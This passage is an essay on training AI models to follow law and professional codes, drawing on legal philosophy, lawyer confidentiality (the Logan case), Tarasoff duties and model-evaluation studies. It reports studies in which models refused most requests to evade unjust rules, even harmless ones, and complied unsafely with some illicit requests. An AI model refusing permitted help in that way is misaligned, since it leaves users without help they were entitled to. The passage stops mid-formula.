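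Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is normally legitimate for a person if she would better follow the reasons that already apply to her by obeying its directives than by judging for herself. A gardener will usually do better to follow the legal limits on pesticides than to work out the toxicology, but she gains nothing by consulting a statute about whether to lie to her sister. On this view the law's authority varies with the person and the subject, and it would also vary with the machine. A model with poor judgement would have reason to defer to the law on many subjects, and less reason as its judgement improved, except where people need a common rule.

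Raz thought that a directive is useful only if people can identify it without reopening the argument it was meant to settle, which puts him at odds with Dworkin. Kolt and colleagues draw on Hart, Dworkin and Raz, and deliberately leave their disagreements unresolved so that people with different views of law can support the project. That makes sense for a survey, but someone writing a grader has to decide cases on which these views conflict, such as whether an heir who poisoned the testator can inherit.

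### An unjust law

In 1944 a German soldier on leave made insulting remarks about Hitler to his wife. She reported him because she wanted to be rid of him. Nazi statutes made such remarks a crime, and a military court sentenced him to death, but the authorities sent him to the front instead. In 1949 a German court convicted her of unlawfully depriving him of his liberty.

In the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958, Hart and Fuller debated the case of a German woman convicted after the war for denouncing her husband to the Nazi authorities. Hart thought that the Nazi statutes had been law, and that if she deserved punishment, it would be more honest to pass an openly retroactive statute than to pretend the old ones had never been valid. Fuller doubted that a regime so reliant on secret and retroactive measures had produced law at all. Both men relied on a report that the court had declared the Nazi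 statutes invalid. A scholar later showed that the court had treated them as valid and convicted her on other grounds.

The practical problem for a machine is simpler. If the wife had asked an assistant trained to follow the law in force to help her write the report, it would have helped, and might have praised her for writing it.

Supporters of law as a source of supervision can reply that a model should follow law only where it respects human rights, but today's human rights declarations presumably miss wrongs that most people don't yet recognise. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects freedom of expression, so it would rule out the Nazi statutes in the informer's case. But it works there mainly because the United Nations adopted it in 1948, partly in response to Nazi crimes. A developer in 1944 couldn't have used it. In the 1950s, the European Commission of Human Rights rejected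 complaints against laws that criminalised sex between men, and the European Court of Human Rights didn't find such a law in breach of the European Convention on Human Rights until 1981.

The declaration also allows laws to limit rights for the sake of morality, public order and the general welfare. Nazi officials would have claimed to be protecting public order. To reject that claim, a model has to judge whether their limits on rights were justified, and the declaration offers only general terms for judging this.

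### Whether language models keep law and morality apart

*Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to compare models with people on such questions. The researchers gave GPT-4 experiments that psychologists had used on people, including one on how luck affects legal judgements. GPT-4's answers correlated highly with people's but differed from them in systematic ways. The paper's 2024 revision covered eight experiments and four models, and the models tended to exaggerate the effects found in people.

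Asking whether someone broke a rule doesn't measure legal judgement alone. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) reports that people and models both gave weight to a rule's purpose as well as its wording when they considered cases such as a blind man taking a guide dog into a restaurant that bans dogs. This held even for cases written after the models' training data ended. Some models' answers varied only about half as much as people's, so a developer who used such a model in place of a group of people would get the typical verdict but underestimate how much people disagree.

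Sympathy for a defendant gives a better test, because it can influence people even when the law stays the same. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an appeal in an imaginary war crimes case, varying how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the decisions of both GPT-4o and students, but sympathy did not. Professional judges showed the opposite pattern. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes this as a contrast between "formalist" judging, which follows legal rules strictly, and "realist" judging, which responds to considerations such as fairness or sympathy.

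GPT-4o evidently kept sympathy out of its legal decisions, but it is unclear whether this means it kept morality out. A war criminal who seems likeable is no less guilty, so ignoring sympathy could be the better moral response as well as the better legal one. A sharper experiment would vary how just the precedent is.

The opposite problem arises when a model's moral leanings override the law. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025), in *Human Realignment*, gave three OpenAI models 41 dilemmas, mostly trolley problems of the kind Mikhail studied. The models were considerably more willing than people to sacrifice one person to save several. Some legal systems forbid that reasoning. Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the government shoot down a hijacked aircraft to save people on the ground, because human dignity rules out weighing lives against each other. A model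 advising a German official would have to follow that principle even if its own leanings differed.

Engel and colleagues therefore told the models which moral approach to take. Telling GPT-4 to decide by duties instead of consequences had essentially no effect. GPT-3.5 was easier to steer, but often refused to decide. GPT-o3-mini followed the instruction about duties but did not balance duties against consequences when told to. All three models are now old, and newer ones may well follow such instructions better.

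Recent models can at least recognise different views of law. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three annotators with legal training answered 14 questions about each of 220 US Supreme Court opinions. One question was whether an opinion leaned towards legal positivism or towards natural law, the tradition that ties law's validity to morality. Pairs of annotators agreed 69 per cent of the time, and leading models agreed with the annotators almost as often.

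The models did less well at applying a judge's outlook. Zheng and colleagues gave them the facts of a case and a profile of an unnamed judge, and asked how that judge would decide. Each case appeared twice, once with a judge from the majority and once with a dissenter, so a model without profiles would score exactly 50 per cent. With profiles, the models averaged 62 per cent. They correctly predicted 83 per cent of the majority judges' decisions but only 41 per cent of the dissenters'. Without profiles, their answers had matched the majority 91 per cent of the time, perhaps because they had learned the outcomes of these cases during training. If so, having learned a court's decision may make it harder for a model to reason from a dissenter's view of the law.

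Researchers can also look inside a model to test whether it separates moral standards from others. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) searched 14 fairly small open models for attention heads, components that carry information between words, that changed the models' moral verdicts. The same heads had about as much effect when the models judged rudeness, imprudence or bad reasoning. Yet when asked which standard was at stake, the models favoured the human annotators' answer 81 to 92 per cent of the time. So a model can identify a question as being about manners and still answer it with the components it uses for moral questions. The study did not include legal rules. If legal judgements rely on the same heads, training a model to condemn illegal acts could easily change its moral verdicts too.

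Models don't refuse every illegal request. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) tested them on unlawful requests based on Chinese and American law. In more than half of the legal scenarios, under 65 per cent of their responses were safe, and for harbouring offenders, fewer than half were.

Language models also often refuse to help when breaking a rule would be justified. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) used a model to write 1,290 requests for help in evading rules set by governments, landlords, employers, families and others. One request came from a journalist working under authoritarian censorship. In the control requests, the rule was fair. In the others, the rule was unjust or absurd, came from someone without authority, was applied unfairly, or deserved an exception in that case. A filter removed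 cases in which a reasonable person could have defended the rule.

The 18 model configurations declined 75.4 per cent of requests to evade defective rules. Many of these refusals were unrelated to the risk of giving out dangerous information, as the models still declined 59.6 per cent of requests that posed no such risk. They helped least often, 22.7 per cent of the time, with justified exceptions to sound rules, a group that would include the driver with the bleeding husband.

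The headline figure probably overstates the failure. Pattison and colleagues counted a response as declining if it suggested a legal alternative without helping the user break the rule, and such a response is sometimes good advice. A real assistant also hears only the user's side. The model that graded the responses marked 57.5 per cent of them as discussing what was wrong with the rule, but human reviewers found that it did so too readily, so the figure is only limited evidence that models often recognise the injustice and refuse anyway.

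The models distinguished fair rules from defective ones to some extent, helping with only 4.2 per cent of requests to evade fair rules, compared with 24.6 per cent for defective ones. Making a model more willing to break rules would not necessarily widen that gap by much. Grok 4 helped most often, with 58 per cent of requests to evade defective rules, but it also helped with a third of requests to evade fair ones.

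## Where professional codes depart from everyday moral judgement

In January 1982 a gunman killed Lloyd Wickliffe, a guard at a McDonald's in Chicago, and the police charged a man named Alton Logan. Another man, Andrew Wilson, soon told his lawyers, the public defenders Dale Coventry and Jamie Kunz, that he was the killer. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Murder verdict sealed by silence*, they had no doubt that he was telling the truth. Firearms tests also linked a shell from the restaurant to a shotgun that police had found where Wilson lived. But lawyers must keep their clients' secrets, so Coventry and Kunz did not tell the court.

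In March 1982 they and a colleague signed an affidavit stating that Logan was not responsible, without naming Wilson. Coventry kept it in a locked box. Two juries convicted Logan, and he received a life sentence. The lawyers had planned to appeal to the governor if Logan faced execution. Wilson agreed that they could reveal his confession once he was dead, and they did so after he died in 2007. Logan left prison the following April, after 26 years, and the state later dropped the charges.

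Logan and Falbaum (2017) recall in *I Served 26 Years for Murder Even Though the Killer Confessed* that after a television report many people wanted the lawyers disbarred, and some wanted them imprisoned for 26 years. Angry viewers aren't a representative sample, but if Wilson had confessed to a neighbour, most people would surely expect the neighbour to go to the police. Kunz thought a lawyer's position was different. He was anguished about Logan, but he owed his loyalty to Wilson, who faced a possible death sentence for killing two police officers.

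### The confession under lawyers' rules

The American Bar Association publishes Model Rules, which states adapt into their own binding rules. Model Rule 1.6 forbids lawyers from revealing information about a client's case without the client's consent, with seven exceptions. The Model Rules date from 1983, but the association's 1969 Model Code, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers’ Duty of Confidentiality, Part I*, also forbade lawyers from knowingly revealing a client's secrets.

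Downey Law Group's *Exceptions to the Duty of Confidentiality* (2026) lists the current exceptions, the first of which lets a lawyer reveal information "to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". That would have covered Logan if the state had been about to execute him, but a life sentence is harder to classify. The New York City Bar Association's *Proposed Amendment to Rule of Professional Conduct 1.6* (2023) notes that an influential summary of the law on lawyers treats the consequences of long imprisonment as serious bodily harm. However, the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Report of the Supreme Court Working Group on the Duty of Confidentiality* (2020) found no court or disciplinary decision that had tested this reading of the Model Rule.

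Massachusetts avoids the problem by letting lawyers reveal a confidence "to prevent the wrongful execution or incarceration of another". The Model Rules have no such provision, according to the Boston Bar Association's *The Impact of Recent Revisions of the Massachusetts Rules of Professional Conduct*. The table applies several rules to a lawyer who knows what Coventry knew while Logan is serving his sentence.

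| Rule | May the lawyer reveal the confession? |
|---|---|
| Model Rule 1.6 | Only if long imprisonment counts as substantial bodily harm |
| Illinois, current rule | If long imprisonment counts as substantial bodily harm, the lawyer must |
| Massachusetts and Alaska | Yes, but the lawyer may also stay silent |
| New Jersey in 2020 | No, because the crime is over and disclosure cannot prevent it |
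| New Jersey, proposed in 2020 | The lawyer must |

An Illinois lawyer in this position today could be in serious trouble whether she speaks or stays silent, because the rule requires her to speak if decades in prison count as bodily harm and forbids it otherwise.

The New Jersey working group thought that Massachusetts and Alaska were the only states with an explicit exception, although the State Bar of Arizona's *ER 3.10 Credible and Material Exculpatory Information about a Convicted Person* also describes a limited one. A majority wanted New Jersey to adopt its own, but the New Jersey Courts' *Rules of Professional Conduct* (2020), which include amendments up to that November, do not contain one. The group found no decisions applying the Massachusetts or Alaska exceptions. A model trained on these rules would therefore be trained on conflicting answers to the same question, with hardly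 any decided cases to clarify them.

### Why lawyers keep such secrets

The usual defence of confidentiality is that it protects the public as well as the client. According to an official comment published by the Kansas Courts, a client who expects disclosure will not speak openly, and the lawyer then loses the chance to talk him out of doing harm. The minority of the New Jersey group pointed out that this justification works differently for a past crime. A lawyer who hears about a planned fraud can warn the client that she will have to report it, and he may drop the plan, but if the crime is already over, she can only report him.

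The minority still opposed an exception, arguing that lawyers would have to warn clients about it at the start and guilty clients would then keep quiet. Without an exception, a lawyer can sometimes persuade a client to come forward in return for immunity or a lighter sentence. The majority replied that lawyers already warn clients about other exceptions, so one more warning would make little difference.

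Whether an exception to secrecy would bring out the truth more often depends on how clients would behave with and without it, and neither side in New Jersey had figures on that. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 clients know that someone else is in prison for their crime. Under strict secrecy, 50 tell their lawyers, who persuade five to come forward. With an exception, the lawyers give their warning, only three clients confess, and the lawyers report all three. The truth then comes out in two fewer cases than under strict secrecy. If eight clients confess and are reported, it comes out in three more.

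A 1994 survey of New Jersey lawyers found that they often stayed silent about clients' planned wrongs even when the rules required them to speak. A model that learned the rules from their text would get a misleading picture of how lawyers behave. If it always followed the rules requiring disclosure, it would breach confidences far more often than lawyers do.

Even if a lawyer discloses a client's confession, the disclosure may not free the person wrongly convicted. In a 1976 Arizona murder case, a lawyer was ready to testify that a client who had since died had confessed to the crime, but the court refused to hear the testimony because the conversation was privileged. The majority in New Jersey thought disclosure could still help by leading to other evidence or prompting prosecutors to look again. *Ordeal by Innocence* (Miller, 2008) argues for an exception to confidentiality, and *Wrongful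 Convictions and Confidentiality* argues for one if courts won't read the existing rule as allowing disclosure.

People who hear about Logan think of one innocent man and two lawyers who could have helped him, not of the clients who might stop confiding in lawyers if the rule changed. Their judgement could still be right, since the effect on clients may be small. But a model trained on a crowd's verdict in this case would learn to disclose, and one trained on the clause would learn to keep quiet. Neither would learn how many clients a rule change would deter, which is the estimate needed to settle the dispute.

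### Role morality

Kunz's defence is an example of role morality, the idea that people's roles give them duties and permissions they would not otherwise have. In *A Meta-Ethics for Professional Morality* (1978), the philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued that professional morality is separate from ordinary morality. Professionals give certain values, such as confidentiality, more weight than other people do. A friend who has promised to keep a secret may break the promise for a good enough reason, but a physician or lawyer needs a much stronger one.

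If Freedman is right, a developer can't label an act right or wrong without knowing the role of the person who did it. Wilson's lawyer should keep the confession secret, but his neighbour shouldn't. Training examples and user requests would both need to identify the role. A model that learned to keep confessions secret, but not that this depends on the role, could easily advise the neighbour to say nothing.

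Mike Martin replied to Freedman in 1981 that professional duties come from ordinary moral considerations, especially people's rights, applied to unusual circumstances. Clients have a right to privacy, they depend on their lawyers, and they have been promised secrecy. Anyone in the lawyer's position would have stronger duties to the client than a stranger would. On this view, a model with good general judgement and sound knowledge of how courts work should be able to reconstruct much of a professional code.

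Researchers could test that by describing a profession's work and clients to a model, without showing it the code, and asking what duties the profession's members should have. They could then compare the answers with the code. The profession would have to be invented or obscure, because a large model has probably been trained on the well-known codes. If the answers closely matched the code, Martin's view would look more plausible, and developers would have less need to teach each code separately.

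Alan Gewirth replied in 1986, calling Freedman's kind of view the "separatist thesis". He argued that a profession may give its members special duties, but only if universal human rights justify the institution behind those duties. Criminal defence can pass this test because people accused of crimes need someone on their side, but an office that plans torture cannot, however carefully its staff follow their code. A learner would therefore need to assess the institution before accepting its rules, and the code's text probably doesn't contain everything needed for that assessment.

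Richard Wasserstrom had made a broader criticism in *Lawyers as Professionals* (1975). One of his examples is a client who wants to disinherit her children because they opposed the Vietnam War. A friend might try to talk her out of it or refuse to help, but a lawyer would normally treat her reasons as none of his business and draft the will. Wasserstrom thought that lawyers were far too ready to set moral considerations aside, and that doing so every day could affect their character.

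Wasserstrom was more sympathetic to criminal defence, where the client faces the power of the state and may lose his liberty or life. The Logan case therefore involves the kind of work in which he thought the lawyer's role was easiest to justify, although protecting Wilson harmed Logan, who was not a client of Wilson's lawyers. Wasserstrom's criticism applies more strongly to a lawyer who helps a rich client find a tax loophole.

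His worry about character could apply to training. A model that learns to ignore other people's interests in legal work might also ignore them when a user asks about a quarrel with his brother. This is only a possibility, and it would depend on how well the model distinguished the two settings, but a developer who trains a model on a professional code should also test it outside the profession.

### Is a code of ethics a mistake?

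John Ladd rejected the idea of an official code of ethics in his 1980 essay *The Quest for a Code of Professional Ethics: An Intellectual and Moral Confusion*. He argued that ethics consists of open-ended reflection and argument, so a committee can't settle an ethical question by voting on it. When an association adds penalties and a disciplinary procedure to its principles, it has made something closer to a legal code. Members may then feel that complying with the code is all they need to do to be ethical.

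Ladd is right that a vote cannot make something true. This weakens the claim that codes are evidence of what is right, unless there is reason to trust the voters. It also suggests that a model with a perfect score on a professional code has learned to comply with the profession's rules, and that its ability to question them would need a separate test. However, people can question a rule and still find it useful to have one. A surgeon can wonder whether the consent rules are right without reopening the question before every operation.

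Davis's defence of codes starts by considering a profession without one. Luegenbiehl and Davis ask readers to imagine an engineer whose employer wants something profitable but dangerous. Without a code, she could object only as a private person, and the employer might replace her with someone less troubled by it. If every engineer refuses such work, each of them risks much less by refusing. Engineers can know from a code what to expect of one another, which private conscience can't show them.

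Luegenbiehl and Davis think an engineer has a duty to follow a code that she did not help write and never promised to obey. They base this duty on fairness, because she benefits from calling herself an engineer and from other engineers' restraint. They add that the duty holds only if engineers generally do act as the code requires.

The text of a code doesn't show whether that condition holds. A learner would also need records of what members do, such as surveys, board opinions or disciplinary decisions, and these are incomplete. The argument from fairness is also awkward to apply to a machine, because a language model doesn't earn a living from calling itself an engineer. A company may well profit from selling it as an engineering assistant, so the duty seems to belong mainly to the company.

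The argument about competition also applies to companies. A developer whose model refuses to hide a building's defects may lose customers to one whose model will hide them. If all developers adopted the same rule, none would lose business by following it. That is a good reason for developers to agree on some rules, but it doesn't show that they should adopt engineers' rules.

### Rules that serve their authors

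An agreement among professionals can also be bad for everyone else. Luegenbiehl and Davis write that a code protects members from "certain consequences of competition", by which they mean pressure to cut corners on safety. But competition also lowers prices, and a code that protected members from that would hurt their customers.

The National Society of Professional Engineers used to forbid its members to submit competitive bids, for simple jobs as well as complicated ones. A client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The government sued, and the society argued that engineers who competed on price would do cheaper and more dangerous work. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled against the society, holding that antitrust law does not let competitors agree to suppress price competition on the ground that competition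 is bad for the public.

The court did not decide whether low bids make buildings less safe, so the ruling doesn't prove that the engineers were mistaken or insincere. But they stood to gain from the claim that low bids are unsafe, which is a reason to be wary of it. Luegenbiehl and Davis suggest that rational engineers would not put anything into their code that people generally consider immoral. That may keep out a clause permitting bribery, but it is much less likely to keep out one that raises fees and is supported by a respectable argument about safety.

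An exception in Model Rule 1.6 lets a lawyer reveal a client's secrets for her own benefit, either to defend herself against accusations about her work or to establish a claim in a dispute with the client, such as a suit for an unpaid fee. New Jersey's 2020 rules also allowed this, but they did not allow a lawyer to reveal a secret to free an innocent prisoner. An ordinary person would probably find these priorities very strange.

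The exception has some merit, since it would be unfair to stop a lawyer from answering a client who falsely accuses her of theft. A comment on Missouri's version applies the same reasoning to fees, since a client should not use the lawyer's duties to cheat her. The exception also has limits. A Missouri opinion described by Downey Law Group allowed a lawyer whose client had reversed a credit card payment to tell the card company that she had done the work, but not to reveal details of the case.

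Standard 1.02 of the American Psychological Association's 2002 ethics code covered conflicts between the code and the law or other governing legal authority. A psychologist had to make her commitment to the code known and try to resolve the conflict. If that failed, she could follow the law or the authority's order. At the time, psychologists were advising on interrogations at Guantánamo Bay and elsewhere, and critics saw the standard as a defence for anyone who had followed orders.

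In 2010 the association removed the permission and added that nobody could use the standard to justify violating human rights. It later commissioned an investigation led by David Hoffman, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin. In a 2015 report, his team concluded that association officials had colluded with the Defense Department to keep the association's 2005 interrogation guidelines loose, mainly to please the department, an important employer of psychologists. Some of the people named in the report disputed its findings and sued.

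The report is stronger evidence about the 2005 guidelines than about the 2002 standard. The association had started revising its code before the attacks of September 2001, and court orders for patients' records were a more ordinary reason to want such a rule. But a clause that is reasonable when a judge asks for a file can be terrible when an officer asks for help with an interrogation. A grader that applied the 2002 text correctly could have passed both the psychologist who handed over the file and the one who helped with the interrogation.

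Developers could look for clauses of this kind by asking who gains when everyone obeys them and whether the people who lose had a say. Rules on fees, advertising and competition deserve particular suspicion, as do rules that excuse members from blame. But a clause can benefit its authors and still be right. Lawyers gain business by keeping clients' secrets, because people hire them partly for that reason, but confidentiality also helps clients get a proper defence. Developers can use this check to find clauses that need an argument from outside the profession, but they have to make that argument separately.

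### What a role's permissions depend on

A general-purpose assistant that learned the lawyer's role perfectly, including when to keep secrets and when to argue for one side, still might not be entitled to act that way. A lawyer's permissions are acceptable partly because people in other roles balance what she does. She can present only her client's side because an opposing lawyer presents the other and a judge hears both. The minority in New Jersey relied on the same idea when they said that any further safeguards against wrongful convictions should come from somewhere other than defence counsel.

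In Logan's case, the other people failed to do their jobs. According to Logan and Falbaum, the police matched the shell to the shotgun within days of Logan's arrest and hid this from his lawyers, and a judge later refused to admit ballistics evidence. Kunz and Coventry could reasonably say that freeing Logan was not their job. But their silence was easier to defend if the people responsible were acting honestly, and Kunz and Coventry knew the result was wrong.

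An assistant may have none of these institutions around it:

| Permission | What supports it for a lawyer | What an assistant may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing only one side | An opposing lawyer and a judge | Anyone to answer the argument |
| Keeping a past crime secret | A trial at which the client needs a defence | A trial, or any legal protection for the conversation |
| Not questioning a client's lawful aims | Courts, and a bar that can punish misconduct | A body that can discipline it |

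A lawyer helping a landlord persuade a tenant to leave might write a one-sided letter and expect the tenant to take it to her own lawyer. If an AI assistant writes the letter, the tenant may have no lawyer, and the letter may never reach a judge. The assistant may also be advising the tenant in another conversation, which conflict-of-interest rules would normally forbid a lawyer to do. In that situation, the assistant has less justification than the lawyer for ignoring the tenant's interests.

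Kolt and colleagues suggest holding a system to the rules for a human doing the same task, but how well those rules fit also depends on the institutions around the task. If the assistant works inside a law firm and a lawyer checks and signs its letters, most of those institutions are present and the lawyer's rules fit fairly well. They fit much less well when a member of the public uses the assistant alone.

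The duty to disclose doesn't transfer easily to an AI assistant either. Wilson's lawyers could question him in person and knew about the firearms tests, while an assistant usually has only what the user has typed. The New Jersey group noted that false confessions are not uncommon, and described an Ohio prisoner who planned to confess in return for immunity and a share of another man's compensation. Suppose that 10,000 users a year tell an assistant that someone else is in prison for their crime, and 20 of them are telling the truth. The rest are writing fiction, joking or testing the system. If the assistant reported everyone, it would make 499 false reports for each true one.

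That is a reason not to copy the Massachusetts exception into an assistant that can contact the police by itself. But the assistant needn't copy the lawyer's silence either. It could urge the user to see a lawyer, explain how innocence projects work, or help write a statement without revealing anything.

### Looking for the balance inside a model

A developer has to examine a model's current behaviour to learn how it combines a role with general morality. Asscher and Musolesi (2026) propose a way to do this in *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*. They describe a model's conduct in professional work by four dimensions: the professional ethics it has picked up, its general ethics, the relationship between the two, and the situation it faces. Either kind of ethics might take priority, or the relationship might allow a compromise.

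Neither professional ethics nor everyday morality is uniform. Lawyers disagree about how to weigh loyalty to a client against duties to the courts or the public. A model may have learned any of these positions from codes, professional forums or examples of professional work, or from the answers that developers rewarded later in training.

The proposed test gives a model a series of scenarios that differ slightly. In one example, the model acts as a legal adviser, and the user confides something that suggests a danger to another person. The threat ranges from vague and dependent on other people to imminent. A researcher raises the danger gradually to find the point at which the model breaks the confidence. Two models that agree about an imminent murder could still have very different thresholds.

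To score a model, a researcher first chooses a benchmark, such as the view most common in the profession, and then measures how far the model's answers are from it. One measure they suggest is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(a) · ln [P(a) / Q(a)]

P(a) is the probability the benchmark assigns to action a, Q(a) is the probability the model assigns to it, and the sum covers all possible actions. Suppose the benchmark for a difficult case is to disclose half the time. A model that discloses 20 per cent of the time has a divergence of 0.22, and so does one that discloses 80 per cent of the time. The first may leave people in danger and the second may breach clients' confidentiality, so the direction of the error should be reported with the score.

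To change a model's threshold, Asscher and Musolesi suggest training it with this reward:

R = α · R_prof − β · D(π‖π_ref)

R_prof is higher when the model follows the desired professional ethics. The second term penalises the model for moving away from its existing behaviour, π_ref, and α and β set the balance between the two terms. The method is standard, but defining R_prof still requires moral judgement, such as deciding how serious a threat must be before a lawyer should speak. Asscher and Musolesi accept this and say that the evaluator's choice of benchmark is subjective.

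Their article is conceptual and reports no tests of any model, so it gives no evidence that models have stable thresholds or that this reward would move them. Models' better scores on confidentiality clauses in TenetBench don't settle either question, because those tests did not raise the danger step by step.

Asscher and Musolesi cite both Freedman and the translation scholar Andrew Chesterman in support of a hierarchy between professional and general ethics. But Chesterman ranks general ethics above professional values, and Freedman does the reverse. A model built on one view would behave very differently from one built on the other.

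Researchers can't tell from a threshold alone whether a model is applying professional or everyday ethics. Suppose a model acting as a lawyer recommends disclosure in 20 per cent of runs when a threat is vague and 90 per cent when it is imminent. It might be weighing a lawyer's duty of secrecy against the danger, or it might be treating the user like anyone else with a secret. If researchers repeated the scenarios with the model acting as the user's friend and again got 20 and 90 per cent, the role would have made no difference. Researchers would also need to test several wordings of each scenario, since a change of phrasing might affect the answers as much as a change in the danger.

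The same approach could test whether a model has learned what a role's permissions depend on. Researchers could ask it to write the landlord's letter twice, changing only whether the tenant has a lawyer. A model that had learned why lawyers may be partisan should take more care not to mislead the tenant about her rights when she has no lawyer, while a model that had learned only to be partisan would write much the same letter both times.

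## Disagreements between and within laws and codes

A lawyer in Massachusetts may reveal a client's confession to free an innocent prisoner, but lawyers in many other states probably may not. Both rules are in force, so removing repealed laws from a corpus would not resolve the conflict. The laws and codes a machine learns from will contain many disagreements like this, and what a developer can do about each one depends on where it comes from.

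| Where the disagreement lies | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Between jurisdictions | Whether a 16-year-old's online purchase is valid | Knowing whose law applies |
| Between professions | Whether someone who hears a death threat must act on it | Knowing the listener's profession |
| Between a law and a code | Whether a physician may help at an execution | Deciding which rule has priority |
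| Between judges in one case | How much weight a precedent deserves | A vote, though it doesn't settle the reasons |
| Behind vague wording | What "reasonable care" requires | A later decision on particular facts |

*CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-year-old who buys a paid online membership. Under Chinese and German law, the contract may depend on approval by a guardian or legal representative. Under Californian law, the minor may be able to cancel it. All three laws protect the minor, but they let different people decide whether the contract stands.

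Rules for different professions can disagree within one state. If a client tells his lawyer that he is about to kill someone, the American Bar Association's model rule allows the lawyer to reveal it. A Californian psychotherapist who hears the same threat from a patient has a duty to act. A neighbour usually has no such duty, since the common law seldom requires people to help strangers.

Law and professional codes can conflict over physicians' role in executions. The American Medical Association's code forbids physicians to take part in a legally authorised execution, for example by monitoring the prisoner's vital signs. North Carolina's statute required a prison physician or surgeon to attend, and in 2007 the state's medical board announced that it might discipline physicians who did more than attend. The prison authorities sued, and in 2009 the state's supreme court ruled four to three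 that the board could not punish physicians for taking part, because that would defeat the statute.

A physician in private practice can comply with both the law and the code by staying away from executions. The prison warden has a harder problem, because the law requires him to have a physician there and any physician who helps violates the code. A dataset with one label per act cannot record this conflict, because labeling the physician's participation "permitted" would be correct under the law but wrong under the code.

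Judges can even disagree about how to use the texts a machine would learn from. Caputo cites *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), in which the US Supreme Court overturned its precedents on abortion. The majority treated following precedent as a norm that allows exceptions, while three dissenting judges accused the majority of abandoning that norm. A model trained on both opinions gets no agreed answer on how closely to follow past decisions.

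It can also be hard to tell whether two rules disagree at all. *RegDivergence-101* (2026) contains 101 pairs of rules on medical research and products from different jurisdictions. Two annotators labelled each pair as agreeing, diverging or silent, and their labels differed on ten pairs. They almost always agreed on which pairs were silent, and most of the difficulty was in telling agreement from divergence. Neither had formal credentials in regulation, and they worked from different instructions, so specialists working from the same instructions might agree more often.

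### Agreements that leave the reasons open

Some disagreements don't show in a law's text because lawmakers chose words that everyone could accept. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), Cass Sunstein describes agreements that people accept without agreeing on what justifies them or on everything that follows from them.

This can happen with a general principle. Legislators may all vote for a duty of "reasonable care" because each expects courts to interpret it as he or she would. It can also happen with a single outcome, which interested Sunstein more. Two judges might agree that a therapist should have warned a patient's intended victim, one because a warning would probably have saved a life, and the other because treating the patient gave the therapist a special responsibility. They can decide the case without either persuading the other.

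Sunstein valued such agreements because they let people with very different moral and religious beliefs live under the same law without giving up their deepest convictions. He accepted that the agreements have limits, since a court that avoids larger questions may leave an injustice unexamined.

Judges who agree on one case for different reasons may disagree on the next. Suppose a hairdresser hears a customer make the same threat. The judge who cares about saving lives might extend the duty to her, but the judge who relies on the therapist's relationship with the patient would not. Because the judges agreed in the first case, a model trained only on outcomes would have no evidence that they would disagree in this one. Their published reasons would reveal the difference, but the model would still need a way to choose between those reasons.

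Graders applying a vague principle such as "reasonable care" rely on their own views of what it means, as they would if told to choose the "most worthwhile" response. The developer may then mistake those views for what the law requires.

### The therapist's duty to warn

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he was going to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they soon let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her.

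In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect someone a patient seriously threatens. Depending on the facts, this could mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. One dissenting judge, William Clark, thought the duty would cause more violence, because patients who expected their therapist to report them would avoid treatment or hide their intentions.

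Some professionals still make that argument, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. The American Psychological Association has advocated leaving the decision to professional judgement. As with lawyers' secrets, part of the dispute is about how people would behave under each rule.

American states have settled the question differently. *The Tarasoff Rule*, a survey of their laws, sorts them into four groups:

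| Rule on warning or protecting a threatened person | States |
|---|---|
| A statute requires it | 23 |
| Court decisions indicate a duty | 11 |
| The therapist may break confidentiality | 10, plus the District of Columbia |
| No guidance from statutes or courts | 6 |

The listing of New York among the ten permissive states is out of date. NCSL reports that a January 2013 law requires the state's mental health professionals to report patients they believe may be dangerous. If a duty to report counts as required action, 35 states require action, nine permit it and six have no rule.

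Even that corrected count is uncertain, because other tallies are quite different. The Carlat Report, a publication for psychiatrists, counts 26 states and Puerto Rico where the duty is mandatory. The insurer Coverys, citing figures from the state legislatures' organisation, lists only four states without a duty. One of them is North Carolina, where *The Tarasoff Rule* finds a duty in court decisions. The tallies differ partly because researchers disagree about when a court has created a duty. Some count a state if its court has said it would impose the duty in a suitable case, while others count it only after a court has imposed the duty. A developer who labelled each state from one of these lists would take a side in that disagreement, probably without noticing.

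The states within a group also differ. According to *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006*, some statutes apply only to imminent danger and others to serious danger, and only some require a specific threat. NCSL lists Arizona, Delaware and Illinois as having different duties for different professions. A statute doesn't always settle whether a duty exists. *Court responses to Tarasoff statutes* (2004) reviewed 76 cases and found that some courts had read their state's statute as creating a duty and others as creating none.

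This variation continued into January 2026, when Audrey Medd of the law firm Wilson Elser described different approaches among the states.

A therapist who gets the rule wrong may stay silent when the law requires a warning, and then the victim may die and the family may sue her. Or she may give a warning that the law doesn't protect, and the patient may sue. At least one psychiatrist has had to answer for a breach of confidentiality after giving a warning.

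### What training does with three rules

Suppose a developer trains a model on statements about whether a therapist must warn the victim, and 50 per cent of the statements come from states that require a warning, 35 per cent from states that permit one and 15 per cent from states without a rule. None of the statements identifies the state it comes from.

The model gives each answer i a probability qᵢ, and wᵢ is that answer's share of the training data. The average penalty is:

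L = −Σ wᵢ · ln qᵢ

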